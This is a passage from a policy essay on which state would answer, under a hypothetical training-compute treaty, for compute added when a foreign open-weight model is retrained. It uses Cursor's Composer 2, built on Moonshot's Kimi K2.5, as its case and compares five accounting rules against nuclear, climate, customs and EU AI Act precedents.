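# Which state answers for the compute added when an open-weight or foreign AI model is modified

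## What is counted when a developer in one country retrains a model from another?

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation that developers may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and inspectors can in principle count computation, so people who want to limit the development of powerful AI have proposed capping it by treaty. No such treaty is in force, and any future one would need a rule for models that cross borders. A developer in one country can publish a model, and a developer in another can train it further. The two governments could then reasonably disagree about which of them answers for which part of the computation used to train the finished model.

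One well-documented case is Composer 2, a model for writing software that Anysphere, the San Francisco company usually called Cursor after its coding tool, released as its own on March 19, 2026. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published earlier that year, and confirmed this only after outsiders spotted the connection. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, then said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had come from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it trained from the same starting point. On its product page, *Composer*, the company puts its own share of that model's compute at 85%.

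Base compute is the compute that earlier developers used on the model before the next developer received it. Added compute is what the next developer uses for further training, and cumulative compute is the sum of the two.

### How a published model becomes a different one

A language model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training adjusts those numbers. Many companies keep their models' weights secret and let customers use the models only over the internet. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and train further. Once a user has a copy, the developer cannot switch it off. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes why this appeals to the Chinese government, whose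 agencies can run such models offline without depending on a foreign provider that might cut off access. A foreign developer retraining a Chinese model has the same independence.

Models are usually trained in stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on selected examples to give the model a speciality or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

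The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of data, most of it code, using sequences of about 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, sequences of up to 256,000. It ended this phase with a short fine-tune on coding tasks. It then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, giving the model programming problems in simulated Cursor sessions where it could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The model produced several separate solutions to each problem. Cursor scored them on whether the code worked and how well it was written, and used the scores to update all of the model's parameters.

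Retraining changed the model a good deal, at least for Cursor's purposes. On CursorBench, the company's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gains on public tests were less even. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of real software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for the base model.

Cursor's experiments also suggest that early training affects the results of later training. Cursor continued the pre-training of a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family at three levels of compute, then gave each version the same short fine-tune and the same RL. Versions with lower prediction error before RL earned higher rewards after it. This was one small experiment, limited to coding. Still, it makes it awkward to disregard base compute once a second developer takes over, because that developer's results depend partly on it.

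### Estimating the compute

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Where a developer publishes no total, outsiders commonly estimate one from the size of the model and the amount of data:

C = 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about 4 more.

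For Kimi K2.5, P in the formula is about 32 billion, the number of parameters active for a given token, rather than the model's full 1.04 trillion. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks ("experts") and only a few blocks operate on each token. It activates 8 of its 384 experts at a time.

The token count takes more care, because Kimi K2.5 is itself a retrained model. Moonshot first built Kimi K2, which it pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Bai, Bao and colleagues report in *Kimi K2* (2025). It then took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from near the end of that run and continued. The Kimi Team, Moonshot's researchers, give the later stages in *Kimi K2.5* (2026): a further 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, followed by 500 billion and then 200 billion tokens that taught the model to handle longer inputs.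 The total is about 31.2 trillion. Anyone who took only the "approximately 15T" tokens in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* launch announcement would miss half of it. The formula then gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.12 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is probably somewhat low. Although it slightly overcounts K2, because Moonshot continued from a checkpoint taken before the end of the run, it leaves out all of Moonshot's own fine-tuning and RL, for which the company gives no compute figure. It also omits some extra computation that long inputs require and the component that processes images, which Moonshot trained on about a trillion tokens but with very few FLOP. Moonshot started that component from SigLIP, a vision model published by Google, so the Chinese base itself derives in small part from a foreign model.

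If the base model's 6 × 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of Composer 2's compute, as Cursor's percentages indicate, the total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor added 1.8 × 10^25. The same base model accounts for 15% of Composer 2.5's total.

| Model | Base compute (FLOP) | Added compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

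Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that both models come from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The base compute in the two rows is therefore the same computation, which Moonshot performed once.

### What Cursor's percentages may include

The added figures are only as good as two brief public statements, and there are several reasons to handle those with care.

Accounts of Robinson's statement differ on what the quarter is a share of. eWeek reports a quarter of the compute, and VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports a quarter of the total compute used to build Composer 2. But The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a quarter of the pretraining. The Decoder's version is hard to believe if taken literally. By the same formula, Cursor would have had to pretrain on about 94 trillion tokens, three times as many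 as Moonshot used, from a mix of mostly code. A share of total compute, with much of Cursor's part going to RL, is more plausible. It also fits Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), which congratulated Cursor on its "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training".

It is also unclear what Robinson counted as the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's chart has separate entries for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training, so the remaining 15% evidently covers both of Moonshot's stages. Robinson's remark about Composer 2 is less specific. If the quarter attributed to the base covered only the stage that turned K2 into K2.5, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor added about 9 × 10^24, half the figure in the table.

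A treaty could sensibly define "training" in RL to either include or exclude the compute used to generate the attempts the model learns from. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the developer then trains once on every token generated, generation makes up about 2 of every 8 FLOP in the RL phase. Cursor ran this generation with a partner, Fireworks AI, on separate clusters in the United States and Europe. It is unclear whether Cursor's 75% and 85% figures include that compute.

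A developer also runs many experiments before the final training run, sometimes on other models, as Cursor did with Qwen. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares AI companies' research spending with the estimated cost of the training runs behind their released models, and finds that the final runs account for less than half. If Cursor counted its own experiments but not Moonshot's, its share of the compute would look larger than it was.

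The percentages may not be shares of FLOP. Cursor trained with 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which are less precise but let a chip perform more operations per second. So a company that calculated its share from chip-hours or cost would get a different answer from one that counted operations.

Cursor also had a motive to stress its own contribution, because Robinson spoke while the company was answering criticism for not mentioning Kimi at launch. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

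Together, these doubts could plausibly change the estimate of compute added for Composer 2 by a factor of two. They are less likely to reverse the main finding, because even at 9 × 10^24, Cursor would have used more compute than Moonshot did. The round figures of 6 × 10^24 for the base, 1.8 × 10^25 added and 2.4 × 10^25 cumulative are precise enough to compare accounting rules, but not to accuse anyone of a breach.

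### Why the entry is disputable

Under a cap, each state would need a ledger of the training compute it answers for. The cap might limit the compute in any single model, a state's total over a year, or both. In each case, someone has to decide how the ledgers should record a model trained partly in one country and partly in another.

Suppose a treaty limited every model to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the United States and China had both joined. Moonshot's 6 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP are each under the limit, but the final model, with a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is over it. If the United States counts only Cursor's compute, neither country has broken the treaty, yet a model is in use that neither could lawfully have trained from start to finish. If the United States counts the total, it is in breach, partly because of computation that took place in another country, under another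 government's supervision, before Cursor had chosen a base model.

The American government could point out that it had no means of inspecting or limiting Moonshot's work. The Chinese government could point out that Moonshot published a model within the limit and had no control over what others did with the weights. Moonshot did have some commercial connection with Cursor, whose access through Fireworks it described as part of an authorised partnership, but a developer who simply downloads open weights needs no such arrangement. Other parties to the treaty would care mainly that a model above the limit was counted against some country.

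Composer 2 is a useful case because Moonshot's base model, Kimi, and Cursor's retraining each account for a substantial share of the compute. If either company had contributed only one percent, most people would call the model the other's. EU guidance sets an indicative threshold at added compute of one third of the original, and Cursor added about three times the original. But that guidance concerns companies' duties in the European market and does not settle the question between states.

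### How common such cases are

Companies now routinely retrain models from other countries, though rarely on this scale. The fullest recent evidence for the United States is a joint report published on November 20 by the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). It examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples of American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen consider the practice dangerous and their report is advocacy, but its facts about adoption come largely from the companies' own documents, briefings and written answers, and the companies had little reason to exaggerate them.

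According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a loose guide to retraining, because a user may never alter a downloaded model or may produce dozens of variants from a single download. The figure does show how large the pool of foreign models available for retraining is. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that firms choose these models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and because they work well.

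Much of this is hard to trace. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use the technology. The chairmen also say that users can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

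Chinese policy encourages reuse of this kind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a theory in which AI leadership depends more on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" than on any single breakthrough model. It leaves open whether China chose this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

National AI projects also start from foreign weights, from China and elsewhere. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian model SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen3. In the same year, the Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a model from Mistral in France. The South Korean operator SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 on Qwen2.5, but later trained A.X K2 from scratch.

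SK Telecom, a large Korean company, trained A.X K2, which has 33 billion active parameters, on about 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The usual formula puts that at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor used roughly ten times as much compute to modify Kimi K2.5 as SK Telecom used to build a competitive model from scratch. It would be odd for a treaty to count SK Telecom's run in full but treat Cursor's as a mere modification.

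Most retraining adds little compute relative to the base model. A developer who trains a model with 32 billion active parameters on another 100 billion tokens, which is already a serious effort, adds about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a third of one percent of the base compute of a model the size of Kimi K2.5. Many fine-tunes are smaller still. The House chairmen cite an assessment in which testers removed most of the safeguards from a new model by the Chinese developer Zhipu for an estimated $4,400. Refusals of harmful requests fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. On the rough assumptions that the money rented advanced chips at $2 an hour and that the chips did useful work at about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it bought around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or one two-thousandth of Kimi K2.5's base compute. Many governments would care a great deal about such a change, even though it adds almost nothing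 to the compute total.

Composer therefore looks like an outlier, and Cursor may not repeat it. The company, whose coding tool is now called Grok Build, is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Developers with access to that much hardware have less need for someone else's base. But as open models grow, a modifier inherits more compute with each free download, and small modifications are in one respect harder for a treaty to handle, because counting the base changes their entries far more. For Composer 2, counting the base raises the American entry by a third, from 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For a $4,400 fine-tune of a model like Kimi K2.5, it raises the entry about two-thousandfold, and the same base would be counted again for every other firm that made a similar change to it.

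## What rules could divide the compute between the two states?

A treaty could assign the compute behind a retrained model in at least five ways. Each distinguishes the releasing state, which has jurisdiction over the developer that published or supplied the base model, from the modifying state, which is responsible for the further training. Governments could dispute which country is the modifying state, since a company and the chips it rents may be in different countries, but each rule divides the compute the same way whichever country it is. Some draft treaties adopt one of the five.

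In the formulas below, B is the base compute and A is the added compute.

| Rule | Releasing state records | Modifying state records |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing-state rule | B + A | 0 |
| Added-compute rule | B | A |
| Inheritance rule | B | B + A |
| Threshold rule | B | B + A if A/B is above a set ratio, otherwise 0 |
| Shared rule | (1 − s) × B | s × B + A |

In the shared rule, s is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the parties would negotiate. If s is one half, half of the base compute moves from the releasing state's entry to the modifying state's. Dividing the total in proportion to the compute each state contributed would give each state exactly the compute it performed, which is the same result as the added-compute rule. A shared rule is therefore a separate option only if the parties divide the base by some other measure, such as a fixed fraction or the revenue each country earns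 from the model.

### One model trained in three countries

Suppose a developer in State R trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it. A developer in State M adds 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the result. These figures roughly match those for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's Composer 2, although Cursor has not published its weights. A developer in State N then adds another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 2.6 × 10^25. The table shows what each state would record if the threshold were one third, as in the EU's guidance for companies, and the shared fraction were one half.

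| Rule | State R | State M | State N | Sum of the ledgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing-state rule | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Added-compute rule | 6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Inheritance rule | 6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Threshold rule (one third) | 6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 0 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Shared rule (one half) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

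Under the inheritance rule, the ledgers add up to more than twice the compute actually used, because R's training appears in three of them and M's in two.

The threshold rule produces two errors. N's developer added only a twelfth as much compute as was already in the model it received, so N records nothing and 2 × 10^24 FLOP is missing from every ledger. R's 6 × 10^24 FLOP appears in both R's ledger and M's. These errors partly offset each other, leaving the sum too high by 4 × 10^24, so an auditor who checked only the sum would not see the size of either error. Under a milder version of the rule, a modifier below the threshold would record only the compute it added. This would count N's contribution but still count R's twice, for a sum of 3.2 × 10^25.

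If a model has passed through more than two countries, the releasing-state rule must also specify which earlier state answers for the added compute. The table assigns all the compute to R. If the treaty instead assigned it to the state that supplied the model most recently, M would answer for N's training. R would then record 2.4 × 10^25 and M 2 × 10^24, and the total would still be correct.

The shared rule also gives a correct sum, but the parties have to keep revising old entries. R's entry starts at 6 × 10^24. It falls to 3 × 10^24 when M's developer retrains the model, and to 1.5 × 10^24 when N's developer does, though nothing further has happened in R.

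### What each state could control

The releasing-state rule looks worst on this test because the releasing state has no authority over the people abroad who train the published model further. If developers in ten other countries each added 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to Kimi K2.5, China would record about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly thirty times what Moonshot used. A rival government could encourage its own companies to further train Chinese models to push China over its limit.

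A government that had to answer for compute added abroad to its developers' models would probably stop them from publishing capable ones. Some people would welcome that, because users can cheaply strip a published model of its safeguards. But the rule would also let a developer planning a very large training run start from any foreign model, however small, and its own government would record none of the compute. The cap would then bind only countries whose developers publish weights.

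Under the added-compute rule, a state records only training that it could have inspected and stopped. All the compute is still recorded if every state in the chain has joined the treaty and every developer reports. If R stayed outside the treaty, no state would record R's 6 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas under the inheritance rule M would still record it.

The drawback is that a state can gain a great deal of capability from a free download without adding to its compute count. Two friendly governments could split a training run that neither could lawfully carry out alone. A developer in one country would publish a half-finished model, and a developer in the other would complete it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) considers a version of this problem while proposing standards for regulating companies. It would count the compute that a developer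 uses, buys or obtains through a partnership, but not the compute used to create open resources that the developer obtains for free.

Their reasons are that records of how such resources were produced are often inconsistent, and that an open model is already available to everyone, so it sets a "zero-effort capability floor". The first reason is practical and applies fairly well to states. The second depends on the limit's purpose, since the floor can reasonably be ignored if the aim is to restrain what a developer adds to the world's capabilities, but not if the aim is to prevent any model above a certain size from existing.

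Casper and colleagues suggest two protections against splitting. A regulator could count a resource that the same developer had openly released in, say, the previous six months. They also define "developer" so that companies in a formal partnership count as one. Both protections would be harder to apply between states. The American and Chinese governments could easily disagree about whether Cursor's partnership with Moonshot was formal enough to make the companies a single developer. Even if they agreed that it was, they would still have to decide which of them recorded the compute.

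Under the inheritance rule, a state has partial control over the compute it answers for. M's government could not have limited the training in R, but M's developer could look up the size of the base model and choose a smaller one before starting. This assumes the published figure is right. If an American regulator had relied on the incomplete token count in Moonshot's launch announcement, the later correction about training in China would have changed the American ledger.

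Under the inheritance rule, Cursor's entry is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP whether it starts from Kimi or does all of that training itself, so a project that large neither gains nor loses by reusing a model. Companies that make small changes fare much worse, because each adds the base model's entire training compute to its country's ledger. Their governments might well tell them to use a smaller base, or the companies might not mention where the model came from.

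The threshold rule's main attraction is that it spares those companies, but it gives everyone else a reason to stop just short of the threshold. A developer that starts from M's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model can add almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP and record nothing. That is more than R's developer used to train the original base. A little more training would cross the threshold and raise the entry from zero to over 3.2 × 10^25. The unrecorded allowance also grows with the base, so the rule is most permissive for the models that would presumably matter most to a treaty. With a base of 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could add 3.3 × 10^25 without recording it, which is more than all the compute in Composer 2. A modifier near the threshold would also benefit from a high estimate of the base's compute, which someone in another country supplies.

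Under the shared rule, a state's entry depends on how many other states retrain the same model, even if it has no dealings with them. If M is the only state to retrain R's model, it is assigned half of the base compute and records 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If nine other states then retrain the same base, the ten states split that half, and M's entry falls to about 1.83 × 10^25. If the treaty instead let each of the ten take half of the base, they would together record 3 × 10^25 FLOP of base compute, five times as much as R's developer performed. The shared rule would also encourage R to publish its models, because publishing would reduce R's own entry and give it room to train something else. That is an odd incentive for a treaty limiting AI development.

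### Limits on models and budgets for states

The choice between the added-compute and inheritance rules depends largely on the kind of cap. If the cap is 2 × 10^25 FLOP on any single model, both M's and N's models would pass under the added-compute rule, as Composer 2 did in the earlier example. The inheritance rule gives the relevant number because a model's capabilities depend on all of its training, wherever it took place. The entries in the three ledgers total 5.6 × 10^25, but this is harmless here because they describe three different models and nobody has reason to add them together.

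A budget limits the training a state may carry out over a period, perhaps to slow development overall or to keep rivals at similar levels. For that purpose, the entries do have to sum to the computation actually performed. Suppose ten American companies each fine-tune Kimi K2.5 with 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Together they perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but under the inheritance rule the United States records about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The country might use up its budget before any company had trained a large model. If the budget were annual, the entry would also include computation from previous years.

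The added-compute rule also makes budgets easier to check, because inspectors can compare the entries with the hardware in a country. Ten thousand advanced chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a state with only those chips cannot have done more than that. Inspectors can't check inherited compute this way, because the chips that performed it were somewhere else.

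The parties could soften the inheritance rule by having each state record a base only once, however many of its companies used it. The ten American fine-tunes would then total just over 6 × 10^24. But every country where anyone had retrained the base would still record it, and for a popular open model that could be most of the treaty's members.

A treaty with both kinds of cap could keep two records, one of each model's cumulative compute and one of the compute each state added. In the example, the record for M's model would show 2.4 × 10^25 and the record for M would show 1.8 × 10^25. This seems better than using one number for both caps. But if R's developer trained a base model right up to the single-model limit, nobody could lawfully fine-tune it, even to improve its Korean. The treaty would need a small allowance for further training, which would bring with it some of the problems of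 the threshold rule.

### How nuclear suppliers keep track of uranium

Governments that export uranium already track it through processing in several countries. In this trade, an obligation is a condition that the supplier's government sets and the importing government accepts, such as a ban on military use. The World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015) compares obligations to flags attached to the material, which accumulate as it crosses borders. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a guide from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium. The uranium goes to Canada for conversion to a gas, France for enrichment, Japan for manufacture into fuel and the United Kingdom for reprocessing.

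American accountants have to record the foreign obligations attached to nuclear material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Obligation Codes* has a code for material with five obligations. Four are to Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom (the European atomic energy community), and the fifth, under a separate heading, is for the centrifuge technology used to enrich the material.

Australia's conditions on its exported uranium are probably the closest working precedent for the inheritance rule, because they also cover new substances made from that uranium. The *Annual Report 2023-24* of Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, lists 238,741 tonnes of Australian-obligated material overseas at the end of 2023, by form and location. The total includes 232 tonnes of plutonium in irradiated fuel, which formed in foreign reactors from uranium already subject to Australian conditions.

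Five governments can place conditions on the use of the same tonne of uranium without inflating anyone's accounts, because these obligations aren't amounts counted against a limit. The precedent therefore supports recording inheritance as a fact about a model. It gives much less support to counting inheritance in a state's budget, where each extra entry would use up part of an allowance.

Nuclear suppliers have not agreed on how much processing creates a new obligation. Under American policy, foreign-owned material becomes subject to American conditions when it is converted, enriched or fabricated in the United States, even if the owner is only paying for the service. Canada does not add its own conditions to material that it imports for conversion and then re-exports. These close allies still treat conversion differently after decades of practice, so states are unlikely to agree quickly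 on when fine-tuning a model creates a new obligation.

Nuclear suppliers also have a rule for mixtures, which is the closest thing in use to the shared rule. Plants process uranium from many owners together, and nobody can separate the atoms by origin afterwards. Under the proportionality principle, if 30 tonnes of Australian uranium are processed with 70 tonnes from elsewhere, 30% of the output is Australian-obligated. A Senate committee, in the Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality*, compared this to banking, where depositors expect the right balance but not the same notes they paid in.

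That works because uranium is interchangeable and gets used up. A tonne in a French enrichment plant is not also in a British one, so accountants can divide the material among its claimants and the parts will add up to the whole. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a hundred developers can each have all of Kimi K2.5, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and there is no fixed stock to divide. A proportion also means less within a single model. Cursor's training updated every parameter, so nobody could identify a particular quarter of Composer 2 as Chinese.

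In the uranium trade, some utilities avoid material with burdensome obligations, even when this makes their fuel purchasing less efficient, according to the World Nuclear Association. The association represents the industry and was arguing for lighter procedures, so it had reason to emphasise the burden. Still, one would expect utilities to behave this way, and under the inheritance rule a developer choosing between two base models would have a similar reason to prefer the one made with less compute.

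### Greenhouse gases, and what happens to emissions nobody claims

National greenhouse-gas inventories are the best precedent for the added-compute rule. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Witi and Romano, 2019), a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidelines, has each country count the emissions and removals within its territory and the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. For carbon contained in products, a country counts emissions "when and where they occur". If a factory in one country makes plastic and an incinerator in another burns it, the first country records the emissions from manufacturing and the second records those from burning.

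Many researchers object that production-based accounting lets rich countries move their emissions abroad by importing goods they used to make. They propose consumption-based accounting, which assigns the emissions from making a product to the country that finally consumes it. *Tracing two decades of carbon emissions using a network approach* mapped these flows among about a hundred countries over twenty years. Individual exchanges became less carbon-intensive, but trade grew so much that the emissions passing from net exporters to net importers still increased. *Towards a unified carbon accounting landscape* explains that consumption-based accounting assigns more emissions to net importers than production-based accounting does, and less to net exporters.

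Governments could have a similar dispute over AI. China's developers publish many of the models that other countries' companies retrain, so its government would lose little by accepting the inheritance rule. Governments of countries that mostly download models would prefer to count only what their own companies add.

The inheritance rule only partly resembles consumption-based accounting, which moves emissions between countries' accounts without changing the world total. *Towards a more effective climate policy on international trade* describes consumption-based accounting as redistributing the emissions that production-based accounting has already counted. This works because a shirt or a tonne of steel ends up in one place, whereas a published model has no single final consumer. If China removed 6 × 10^24 FLOP from its ledger each time a foreign company retrained Kimi K2.5, its entry for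 the model would be negative after the second retraining. If China kept the base in its ledger, as the inheritance rule provides, every foreign retraining would add the base to the world total again.

Climate researchers have also proposed middle positions. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) lists six other methods, including shared responsibility and responsibility based on value added. A compute treaty could borrow from them to choose the fraction for a shared rule. But they remain proposals in the research literature, and the IPCC's guidelines still count emissions by the territory where they occur.

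A few exceptions in the guidelines resemble the releasing-state rule. When a lorry fills its tank in one country and drives into the next, the country that sold the fuel records all of the carbon dioxide. When a country injects carbon dioxide underground for storage, it answers for later leaks, including gas that escapes across a border. These arrangements make sense because fuel sales are easy to measure and the injecting country chose and licensed the site. The quantity of carbon is also fixed in both cases, so the responsible country knows the most it could have to record. A country whose developer publishes weights can't know the most compute it could have to record, because others may train the model further without limit.

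States may fail to agree on any rule, as they did for emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* describes the options that the UN climate convention's scientific advisory body considered for aviation, including allocating emissions to the country that sells the fuel, the airline's home country, or the country of departure or destination, or not allocating them at all. Countries have in effect settled on not allocating shipping and aviation emissions, which they leave out of their national totals and report separately. The Kyoto Protocol directed its richer members to pursue reductions through the UN's aviation and shipping agencies.

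Selin (2021) traces the political debate about shipping emissions back to the 1990s and notes that, without more ambitious measures, emissions could rise to up to 50% above their 2018 level by 2050. Negotiators have not settled the issue. The UNFCCC's *Compilation of views of Parties on possible elements of draft conclusions* (2024), a working text from that year's climate conference, opens with paragraphs in square brackets, which mark wording the parties have yet to agree on.

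The compute used to retrain models could easily be left out in the same way. R and M could each have a respectable argument that the other should record it, and they might both sign only a treaty that omits it. The climate system at least reports what it omits on a separate line, so that the world total is complete. A compute treaty could make better use of a separate line. Each state would count the compute it added in its total and report inherited compute below, outside the total. That would be one way to keep the two records, and it would let other governments see when a model had passed a limit even though no single country's training had.

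Most training takes place in large data centres with known addresses, while emissions from a ship or aircraft in the middle of the Atlantic are difficult to locate. The disagreement over models is mainly about which state should answer for compute whose location is undisputed.

### Customs rules for goods made in several countries

Customs officials have to assign a single country of origin to goods made in several countries, because tariffs and quotas depend on it. The WTO's *Agreement on Rules of Origin* sets out the principle that the origin is the country of the "last substantial transformation". Under this threshold rule, a foreign product becomes a product of the country where it is processed only if the processing changes it enough, and minimal operations are not enough.

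The agreement recognises three main ways to decide whether the work done on a product is enough. Officials can ask whether the work moved the product into a different tariff category, added a set percentage of the product's value, or included an operation that the rules name. The EU's one-third test for modified models resembles the percentage method, but uses compute instead of value.

Naming operations might suit models better in some respects. A treaty could provide, for example, that continued pre-training always makes a new model and that a fine-tune to change the style of answers never does. But the size of an operation can be a poor guide to its effect. Customs law can disregard minor processing because repacking a product seldom changes what it does, whereas stripping a model's safeguards often changes what the model does and takes very little compute.

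Customs practice also shows the risk of agreeing on a principle and leaving the details for later. The principle of the last substantial transformation was to bind WTO members fully once they had harmonised their rules product by product. The agreement gave them three years to do this, but they have never finished. More than twenty years after governments concluded the agreement, they all recognised substantial transformation, but there was still "wide variation" in how they applied it, according to the WTO website as quoted in a course text, *Rules of Origin* (2016).

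If a French plant converts uranium oxide from Namibia, for example, some customs authorities may consider the product French, but Canada's would still consider it Namibian because they do not accept conversion as a substantial transformation. This disagreement is a nuisance for importers, but it would be more serious in a compute treaty, because two governments with different thresholds could each conclude that the other should record a model, and neither would record it.

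A new customs origin also replaces the old one. Once the French authorities decide that the material is French, they no longer treat it as Namibian. If a compute treaty followed this rule literally, R would remove the base model's compute from its ledger when M's developer retrained the model. The three ledgers would then show 0, 2.4 × 10^25 and 0, with no double count. That would be reasonable for steel that has become part of a car, because the steel is no longer available for anything else. But the base model is still on R's servers after the retraining, and anyone can download it again, so R could hardly record nothing for a model that its own developer trained and still offers.

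## When does EU law treat a modifier as the provider of a new model?

The European Union has already had to decide how much retraining makes a new model, though it did so to divide duties among companies rather than compute among states. Its AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. If another company retrains the model and offers the result, regulators need to know whether that company is now a provider too.

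The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, answered this question in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

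### From a recital to a fraction

The guidelines start from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, where the legislators wrote that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models" but did not explain when this happens. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not specify whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply after a modification.

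A downstream modifier is anyone, other than the original provider or someone acting on its behalf, who changes a model. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission rejected the strictest reading, in which any modification would create a new provider. It relied on the Blue Guide, its handbook for EU product law, which allows regulators to treat a product as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type.

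Because a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission added a numerical indicator, the one-third criterion. With A for the added compute and B for the base compute, it considers the modifier to be a provider if:

A / B > 1/3

Kimi K2.5 was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to make Composer 2, about three times the base model's compute and nine times the threshold.

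The Commission draws the line here because it expects this much training to change a model enough that regulators, and companies building products on the model, will need new documentation. It also expects that the modifier will probably have used a lot of new data, which matters because providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Finally, it reasons that if the original model posed a systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

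The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Suppose the original developer trained a model with P parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains it on another d tokens. By the usual formula:

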